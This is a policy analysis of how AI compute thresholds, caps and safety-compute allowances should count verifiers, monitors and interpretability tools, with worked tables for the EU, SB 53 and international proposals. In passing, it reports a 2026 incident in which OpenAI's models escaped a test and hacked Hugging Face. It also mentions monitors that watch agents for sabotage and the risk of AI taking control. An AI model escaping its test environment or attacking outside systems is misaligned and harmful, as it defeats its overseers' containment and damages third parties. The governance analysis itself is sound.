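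Listing safety compute separately avoids the disincentive while letting the regulator see how much a developer has left out. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes independently audited, company-wide reports that distinguish safety research from other AI research. A report on one model could use the same categories. Dean and Larsen also propose that companies describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that they classify as not advancing capability, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A mislabelled project that used 5% of the compute in that category would have about a 79% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that used 1% about a 26% chance.

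The best arrangement is probably to count the compute of safety tools once they feed into training and list the rest separately. The list would be most useful where the regulator can act on it. Erben and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. If a developer reported 9.75 × 10^24 FLOP and a further 8 × 10^23 of exempt safety work, the office could ask to see the records and test the model. Under a law that relies on the threshold alone, a regulator who found the list suspicious could only challenge how the developer classified each item.

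## How the counting rule changes which models are covered

Suppose a developer builds a main model, a verifier that grades its answers, a safety classifier and interpretability tools, and also runs safety evaluations. The developer trains the verifier from scratch, freezes it before reinforcement learning begins and uses it only for the main model. The safety classifier only blocks harmful requests after release, and no results from the interpretability tools or safety evaluations are used in training. The table shows how much of this hypothetical project's compute each rule counts, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

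| Activity | EU guidelines | Erben and colleagues | Everything | Everything except safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning, main model only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Running the verifier during training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training the verifier | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safety classifier | – | – | 0.2 | – |
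| Interpretability tools | – | – | 0.5 | – |
| Safety evaluations | – | – | 0.3 | – |
| Total | 9.8 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 11.8 |

Only the last two totals exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Both use Casper and colleagues' broad rule, the first without its safety exemption and the second with it. The exemption removes 10^24 FLOP but doesn't change whether the model is covered, because the compute used to train the verifier is enough to take the total over the threshold.

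The EU total of 9.8 is 2% below the threshold. It includes the compute for running the verifier, which the Commission's guidelines do not mention but imply should count. Without that compute, the total is 8.8. Erben and colleagues' total can also fall, because running the verifier accounts for about 11% of it and so qualifies for their 20% exemption. The developer could then report 8.5.

A broader counting rule has the same effect as a lower threshold. The next table shows how much pre-training compute a developer could use before reaching 10^25 FLOP, if the other activities stayed in the same proportion to pre-training. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP.

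| Rule | Total | Difference from 9.8 | Pre-training at which the total reaches 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, verifier untracked | 8.5 | −13% | 8.2 |
| EU guidelines, running the verifier left out | 8.8 | −10% | 8.0 |
| Erben and colleagues | 9.5 | −3% | 7.4 |
| EU guidelines | 9.8 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Everything except safety work | 11.8 | +20% | 5.9 |
| Everything | 12.8 | +31% | 5.5 |

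Most of these differences are smaller than the 30% error the Commission accepts. A developer whose true total is 9.8 could honestly report anything from 6.9 to 12.7. Only the total that counts everything falls outside that range, and it does so slightly.

The choice of rule still matters because a broader rule raises every developer's total, whereas measurement errors can go in either direction and may partly cancel out across many models.

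### Larger and smaller projects

At a tenth of the size, the project's totals range from 8.5 × 10^23 to 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP. All are far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well above its figure of 10^23 for general-purpose models, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

At ten times the size, every total is far above the EU threshold, but the totals fall on both sides of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The main model's pre-training and reinforcement learning take 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the compute used to run the verifier raises the total to 9.5 × 10^25, counting private synthetic data raises it to 9.8 × 10^25, and counting the verifier's training raises it to 1.18 × 10^26. Whether SB 53 covers the model therefore depends on whether training a separate verifier counts as part of reinforcement learning, which the law leaves unclear.

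The highest total in the table is about 1.5 times the lowest. For a project with these proportions, the choice of rule can affect its status under EU law only if its lowest total is between about 6.6 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The range is wider for developers that rely more on auxiliary models. If the developer in the table used twice as much compute to train and run its verifier, the highest total would be 1.9 times the lowest.

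A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the growth in training compute. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows 1.5-fold in just over three months. A developer that stays below a threshold because of a narrow rule will therefore probably exceed it with its next model.

### How many models are near a threshold

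Nobody outside the companies can count the models near a threshold with much confidence. The Our World in Data chart draws on Epoch AI's list of 1,102 notable models. About half of them, including many of the newest leading models, have no compute figure. Our World in Data defines the figures as covering pre-training and fine-tuning, and its definition doesn't mention auxiliary models.

Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecast can be used to estimate roughly how many models the choice of counting rule would affect. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, of which 45 to 148 would be above 10^26. That leaves very roughly 60 to 160 between the two thresholds. Suppose these models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a similar density just below 10^25. The narrowest and broadest rules differ by a factor of 1.5, which covers about 18% of a tenfold range, so choosing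 between them would change the EU status of about 10 to 28 models. Deciding only whether running a verifier counts would affect about 3 to 7. These estimates assume that every developer uses auxiliary models in the same proportions as the hypothetical developer.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which showed how far off outside estimates can be. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models took considerably less and that some advanced the frontier of capability.

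Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI companies' training compute, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In a reply to backslashN, he now puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below the 10^26 threshold. He thinks the more capable Mythos and Fable models probably took more. By his new estimate, his earlier guess was at least three times too high for the models below the threshold. That error is larger than the gap between any two rules in the table.

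Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and less precise operations are faster. Nesov puts the difference at 4.4-fold on Nvidia's Rubin chips, so two training runs that occupy the same chips for the same time could differ more than fourfold in FLOP. Our World in Data makes no adjustment for precision, and SB 53 simply counts "integer or floating-point operations".

The disclosure also weakens the case for compute as a measure of capability. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and warns that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss some capable models. Nesov estimates that new pre-training methods in 2026 let developers reach the same capability with about a third of the compute. If he is right, a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP could be trained with 5 × 10^25 and be just as capable, and counting its verifier's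 compute, under any rule, would probably not bring the total back above the threshold.

McCandlish gives the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the incident, which McCandlish blames on the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, emphasizes that SB 53 is narrower than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, so the threshold may not be the only reason.

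### Lowering the threshold

Lawmakers could make disputes over auxiliary compute matter less by changing what brings a developer or model under the law. California already has criteria for comparing the options. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.law) requires the annual review of SB 53's definitions to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The choice may soon matter more, because *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards.

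In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic had supported SB 53's higher threshold as a starting point. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. He acknowledges that he can't see its competitors' figures.

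A threshold of 10^25 would cover the hypothetical project at ten times its original size under every counting rule, since each rule gives a total at least eight times the threshold. But the original project would then be near the threshold, so its coverage could depend on the rule. Lowering the threshold therefore moves the accounting problem from the largest models to smaller ones, where mistakes probably matter less.

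The drawback is that the law covers more models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, about twice as many models exceed 10^25 FLOP as exceed 10^26. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. Anthropic's additional test of revenue or spending would exclude most of these start-ups.

A lower threshold also becomes outdated. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* objects that, as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss models as powerful as those it once covered. It says efficiency doubles every 16 months, but that rate is now too low. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about four and a half years of progress. The same cut would offset about two years at the threefold yearly improvement that earlier research found for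 pre-training, and about ten months at a 16-fold yearly improvement.

*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary of SB 53 by the law firm Orrick, describes the opposite problem, that growing investment could bring more and more developers under the law. The law can have both problems at once, covering ordinary models from companies that use a lot of compute and missing dangerous ones from companies that use less. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting policymakers replace a measure as well as update its value.

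Regulators could also simplify the count by including only the main model's own pre-training and reinforcement learning, and lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. For projects with the same proportions as the hypothetical one, this would cover the same models as counting everything against the original threshold. Developers would not have to track their verifiers or forecast how often they would run them. But the lower threshold would also apply to developers that hardly used auxiliary models, and it would not fully make up for the uncounted compute of developers that relied on them heavily.

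### Testing the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. A company-level test doesn't require assigning a verifier's compute to any one model, because the company pays for all of it.

Anthropic's spending test also makes small differences in accounting less important. At Heim and Koessler's prices, all the compute in the original hypothetical project costs about $9 million. The highest and lowest totals differ by about $3 million, or 0.3% of the test's $1 billion threshold. Few companies spend so close to $1 billion that the cost of one verifier would decide whether they are covered.

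Revenue also does well on California's criteria. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run, and auditors may already have checked its accounts. Research spending is a little harder to verify, because companies have some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as research.

Company-level tests also create accounting problems. A software company that adds an AI assistant to its office programs has to decide how much of the subscription price is "AI-derived revenue". A parent company could stay below the threshold by dividing its AI business among subsidiaries, unless the law adds their revenue and spending together.

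More seriously, a test based only on company size misses small developers, even if they build dangerous models. As training becomes more efficient, more small companies will be able to build them. Anthropic's framework has this gap too, because a company has to meet both the compute test and the size test. A law could close the gap by covering companies that meet either test, but then whether a small developer near the compute threshold is covered would again depend on how compute is counted.

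Under Anthropic's framework, compute helps decide whether a company is covered, but not which of its releases need new documentation. A developer must publish documentation for a covered model released for general access if the model is materially more capable in a risk area than the company's earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar capability.

A test that combines compute and spending makes it easy for most companies to see whether they are covered. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional illustration by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation of how its proposed law might work, describes a test of this kind as "self-executing" because a company's own engineers and lawyers can apply it. But the fictional company is planning a run with four times the threshold compute. The test would be harder to apply to a run at 90% of the threshold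 that used a large verifier. The group's blueprint for the law sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so many models like Anthropic's 2026 releases could fall below it however regulators counted their verifiers.

### Testing capabilities directly

A threshold based on what a model can do would not require counting operations. If a verifier made the main model better at finding weaknesses in software, tests of that ability could detect the improvement whether the verifier took 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

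The disadvantage is that a developer can't be sure before training whether the law will apply, because testers need a model to test. *The Frontier Scenario* accepts this delay. Its fictional company notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, and government evaluators then have 30 days to test the model. The evaluators also need the company's compute and access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

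Results can also depend on who runs the tests. In the same invented scenario, the company's own tests place the model just below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, but the government's evaluators get it to do more and place it above. Real tests have the same problem because they show only what the testers managed to get a model to do. A company near a capability threshold would have a reason to test less thoroughly, much as one near a compute threshold has a reason to leave its verifier out of the count.

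Better tests are also becoming harder to make. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure. Their organization, METR, specializes in such tests, so a government agency starting from nothing would probably struggle more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed law for developing its other parts much more fully than its measurement methods, threshold definitions and the institutions that would assess models.

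Pre-training loss is a simpler measure of capability, because companies can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training without knowing how many operations went into the model or into any auxiliary model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would stay below a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models' behavior.

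But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, where verifiers are mostly used, so a limit based on loss alone would leave out both the compute for running verifiers and the abilities the main model gained from them.

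## Auxiliary compute under caps and public disclosure

A developer that crosses a compute threshold can still train its model if it accepts the legal duties. A compute cap removes that option, so counting auxiliary models may leave less compute for the rest of the training run. Suppose an international agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer plans to use 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a main model and 2 × 10^23 to run a verifier during the training. If the verifier counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^24, and the developer has to cut 10^23 from the main model, the verifier or both. If it doesn't count, the developer can keep the verifier and use the full 10^24 for the main model.

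Several proposals from 2026 would instead limit what a whole company does with its compute. They aim to "pace" AI development, which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. A company-wide cap removes the need to decide which main model a verifier belongs to, but someone has to classify the kind of work the verifier does.

### Capping all research or only some of it

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on all the compute an AI company uses for research and development (R&D). Below the cap, the company would pay a tax that rises with its use, and a separate cap on single training runs would guard against evasion. Verifiers and interpretability suites are part of R&D, so both would presumably count toward the cap. A company would then gain nothing by labeling a project safety research.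 But compute used for safety research would leave less for making models more capable, and a company under pressure from competitors might cut the safety research first.

If a cap covers only capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more capable, safety research no longer competes for a limited allowance. But a company can then exceed the cap by passing off capabilities research as safety research. Even a small mislabeled share could be a large amount of compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. One percent of that is about $400 million, which would buy more than 50 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

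A tax makes mislabelling less rewarding than a cap does, because the company saves only the tax on the mislabelled work. Under a cap, a company that mislabels work can do work that would otherwise be forbidden.

Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest definition, which would be easy to apply and hard to evade, would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They also think it matters little how a rule classifies activities that need very little compute. Training a small misuse classifier needs very little, but running a large monitor on all of a company's traffic does not.

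### Dean and Larsen's plan

Dean and Larsen propose audited reports as the first step in their plan and moving compute away from capabilities research as the second. For an R&D job, a company's log would list the person responsible, the code, the datasets and any other jobs it started. For a monitoring job, the log would record the model, the number of tokens and the jobs being monitored. It would also include the text the monitor read, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep that text.

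The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then have AI and human reviewers classify each job as capabilities work or not. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Because the reports count chip time, a monitor that mostly reads would make up a smaller share of the total than if they counted operations.

Capabilities compute includes anything with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. A verifier that grades computer code during reinforcement learning clearly counts. A reward model for refusals probably does too if it also makes the main model's answers more helpful. An interpretability suite counts as non-capabilities R&D only if it has "minimal" benefits for capability. A project with a small capability benefit could therefore fit both definitions. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they have no crisp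 definition. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot use non-capabilities compute for work that greatly improves their models.

Monitors that check for misuse have their own category, called safeguard classifiers. Monitors that watch a company's own agents for sabotage don't quite fit that description and would probably count as internal use for safety.

The table shows the example that Dean and Larsen give for a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

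| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total is the sum of the first two rows, and it falls from 66% to 20%. It includes customer use when the company later trains on the conversations.

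The share of compute for safeguard classifiers nearly triples, mainly because there is more customer traffic to check. Classifiers use about 19% as much compute as customers do in the first case and 21% in the second, a difference small enough to come from rounding. That ratio is close to OpenAI's peak figure for monitors that reason, and far above the 1% that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers. If the company in the example cut this overhead to 1%, the classifiers would need about 0.5% of its compute instead of 11%. A reader of the public report might conclude that the company had nearly stopped monitoring, even if the new classifiers caught more misuse than the old ones.

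This is a good reason not to judge safety by the share of compute a company spends on it. It is also a reason to cap capabilities research directly instead of only requiring more monitoring. Without a cap, a company that made its monitors more efficient could put all the saved compute into capabilities research.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They don't expect this to be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control from people, and would use the year to set up a more lasting policy. They published the plan quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

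*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives another way to estimate the effect of a cap. It models progress in AI software as proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 times R&D compute to the power of 0.45. If labor stays the same, cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 20% lowers the rate of progress to (20/66)^0.45, or 58% of what it was. The real slowdown could be larger, because AI agents do part of the research labor and need compute to do it. Tadepalli argues that growth in R&D compute has contributed enough to Anthropic's recent acceleration to favor rules that limit R&D compute.

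### Mislabelled work and the limits of an audit

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see goes to the uses the company has reported and that the company has no other compute. A chip inventory can help with the second check but does little for the first, because a company may disclose a job but misreport its purpose.

Dean and Larsen worry most that a company will move work to other firms' chips or classify capabilities research as something else. Neither requires anyone to lie outright. Staff at a company that must stay below a cap have a reason to describe doubtful projects in the most favorable way, and many such small decisions can add up. Dean and Larsen also consider the possibility that executives deceive the auditor, or that employees hide work from the executives.

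Part of their remedy is for companies to state explicitly, in a document that carries legal penalties for false statements, that they are not moving or misclassifying capabilities work. A company could first make this statement in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in its financial disclosures. Executives who sign the statement would want to be sure it was true, so they would probably order their own checks.

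Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They think an auditor could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under significant pressure to get around the method.

If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error is tolerable for estimating how much progress slows but large for enforcing a cap. A company that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%. By Tadepalli's formula, its rate of progress would be 66% of the original instead of 58%, so most of the slowdown would remain. Under a 15% cap, the company could use up to 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

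For safety research, the same error could make the report nearly meaningless. Non-capabilities R&D takes 4% of compute in the example without pacing, so an error of 6% of compute is larger than the whole category. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, 6% is about $2.4 billion a year. An audit with this error could show that a company had cut capabilities research deeply, but not that it had raised safety research from 4% to 6%.

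Auditors may also be unable to show the public how they reached their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers had a high level of access to the company. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that confidential information would not help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and say which of its findings depended on that information.

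A compute audit would face the same conflict. A research project's classification depends on what its researchers are trying to discover, which is often what a company most wants to keep secret. The 30 or so project descriptions that Dean and Larsen want published would help outsiders check the classifications only if they were specific, and companies would most want to redact specific descriptions. If companies redacted them, the public would have to trust the auditor's judgment about most of the classifications.

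### What companies have disclosed

In September 2026, Anthropic published a first set of figures about its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures cover the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents' actions, and how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes, the allocation figures are for 13 to 20 July. During that week, safety work used about 6% of the company's R&D compute, and AI-driven R&D used about 12%. These categories may overlap, because an AI agent can do safety research.

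The 6% is a share of R&D compute, so it presumably excludes the monitors that screen customers' conversations. The figures EconoTimes reported don't show whether the 6% includes monitors that watch Anthropic's own research agents. Anthropic measures oversight of those agents separately, although running the monitors also takes compute.

Dean and Larsen's example without pacing closely matches this figure. In that example, non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all compute and 6% of R&D compute (4 out of 68). In their example with pacing, it rises to 37% of R&D compute (11 out of 30). A company could reach that percentage mostly by cutting capabilities R&D. If it had cut capabilities R&D to 19% of all compute and left non-capabilities R&D at 4%, the non-capabilities share of R&D compute would still have risen to 17%. A regulator that sets a target for safety research therefore needs to specify what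 the target is a share of.

Because one week is a short period, a large training run that starts or ends can change the percentages a great deal. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate on pacing. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor these measurements, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require evaluators with employee-like access, along with a speed limit on AI-led research.

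Other companies have published much less that is comparable. OpenAI's figure of up to 16% for safety reasoning covers only some product launches. Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai separate final training runs from other R&D, but not safety research from capabilities research. OpenAI and Anthropic have published curves of their models' pre-training loss over time, as Kaplan describes, but these track how good the models became, not how the companies used their compute.

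### Requiring a minimum for safety

A government could require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for purposes other than capabilities research, instead of capping that research. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. The company would have to publish the code and results of projects in the 25%, with limited exceptions, so an auditor would not have to decide whether each one was really safety research.

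Publication substitutes for judging the label because it reduces what a company gains by cheating. If a company used this compute for capabilities research, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the results for free. Publication also makes blatant cheating easy to notice. The AI Futures Project recognizes that companies may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter most. It would therefore allow exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions.

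This approach works well for interpretability suites. For example, Google DeepMind chose to publish both Gemma Scope suites, which other researchers can use to study Gemma. Monitors are a poor fit for this approach because publishing a monitor's code would help attackers look for its weaknesses, and its results may reveal what customers wrote.

Monitors also use too much compute to fit in elsewhere. If they use a fifth as much compute as the customers they protect, a company that devotes 70% of its compute to customers needs another 14% for monitors, which leaves only 5% after safety research. The simplest solution is to count monitors as part of serving customers, so the 70% would split into about 58% for customers and 12% for monitors. Under this rule, a company would have little reason to exaggerate its monitoring, since a needlessly large monitor costs money and doesn't improve the main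 model unless the company trains on its output. The AI Futures Project already wants companies to agree not to train on data from customer use, and the same ban could cover a monitor's labels.

Requiring a lot of safety research could still speed up capabilities research. In estimating the effects of its plan, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% for safety would improve capabilities as much as another 5% used directly for them, doubling effective capabilities research from 5% to 10%. It recommends starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities, and raising the minimum only after seeing what the research produces.

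Extra safety compute can also come from the services customers use now instead of from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, the better source depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology. If they would gain a lot, delaying it does a lot of harm, so it is better to take compute from current services. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capabilities research too. Promising a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well the research works has little downside in the model, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. Safety labels are also hardest to check in that case.

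Another AI Futures Project proposal would restrict the use of auxiliary models by age instead of compute. Companies could use AI for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Ideally, the rule would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. Without the exemptions, a company could not use its newest model to check the work of its research agents.

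### Proposals for international limits

The strictest proposals would ban large training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The agreement would forbid pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal, but inspectors would monitor it. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

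The table applies these limits to auxiliary models from earlier examples, on the assumption that the agreement treats each of them as an AI model.

| Activity | FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training a verifier from scratch | 2 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Fine-tuning an existing model into a verifier | 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Training a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 | About 10^23 | Allowed but monitored |
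| Training the first Gemma Scope suite | About 6.5 × 10^22 | Allowed, and monitored if it counts as one run |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B into a monitor | 1.7 × 10^20 | Allowed |
| Running a small monitor on a trillion tokens a day for a year | 1.5 × 10^25 | Outside the training limits |

The limits would hardly affect today's interpretability tools, because even a very large suite consists of many small training runs. They would affect verifiers much more. Since the limits apply to training, a developer could still run a large monitor, but any large group of chips the monitor used would have to be registered.

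*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement methods in eight proposals for international agreements. The proposals by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre all require an authority's approval before training and include a way to shut chips down remotely. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would also license developers or users. Under those two proposals, a large verifier or interpretability run that came within the rules would need permission. These methods do not themselves exempt safety work, although an authority could approve such runs more readily. Scher and colleagues would add on-site inspectors and, in some cases, limit how many operations a chip can perform per second, which would restrict a monitor as much as a training run.

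Prior approval has an advantage over a written exemption because the authority can examine a particular project before it starts. It can ask for the code, set conditions on how the developer uses the results and refuse doubtful cases. This is practical for the few interpretability runs that need more than 10^22 FLOP, but it would be impractical for the thousands of smaller jobs in a company-wide log. Prior approval also gives the authority a lot of power, since it could favor some developers by accepting their safety claims more easily.

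Secret training would undermine any of these limits. Rahman calculates that a developer could reach 10^24 FLOP with two groups of 16 H100s, each just small enough to avoid registration, for about $1.6 million in hardware. Reaching 10^25 would take 34 groups of a similar size with newer chips and cost about $31 million. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread across separate sites than pre-training, so a developer could probably hide a verifier more easily than a main model. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and writing registration rules that also consider chips' memory.

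Larger sites can be hard to find too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more and may miss smaller ones. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a month, ten times the pre-training limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement.

### Whether anyone could check a safety allowance

An allowance for safety work requires inspectors to tell what a job is for, but current tools are much better at detecting that a job is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. Software that watches signals such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Even perfect accuracy would not show whether the training was for safety work, because a verifier is usually a language model,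 and training one would look much like training a main model.

H100 chips already have counters that record the operations they perform, but Ansari notes that these counters were not designed to resist tampering. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. They would make totals more reliable but could not separate safety work from other work. For agreements between rival countries, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly suggests that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

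Inspectors can learn more by rerunning part of a job, a method that Scher and colleagues include. If a developer declares that it trained a sparse autoencoder, an inspector can run the same code on the same data and compare the results. This would expose a developer that had secretly trained a chatbot instead. It would not show whether the developer later used the autoencoder's features to improve a chatbot, so the inspector would also need to check whether later jobs used its output.

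An allowance for monitors would be easier to check than one for safety research. Inspectors can use a monitor's logs to see which traffic it processed, and can compare the amount of monitoring with the amount of traffic. Classifying research as safety research requires a judgment about its future benefits, and experts may disagree.

A cap could therefore exempt monitors, however much compute they use, as long as the company does not train on their output. Verifiers that help train the main model would still count toward the cap. Safety research could have a fixed allowance, such as 5% of the company's compute. If capabilities research were capped at 20%, a company that misused its whole safety allowance could reach at most 25%, and the regulator would know that limit in advance. The company could do more safety research than the allowance covered if it published the extra work or counted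 it toward the cap.
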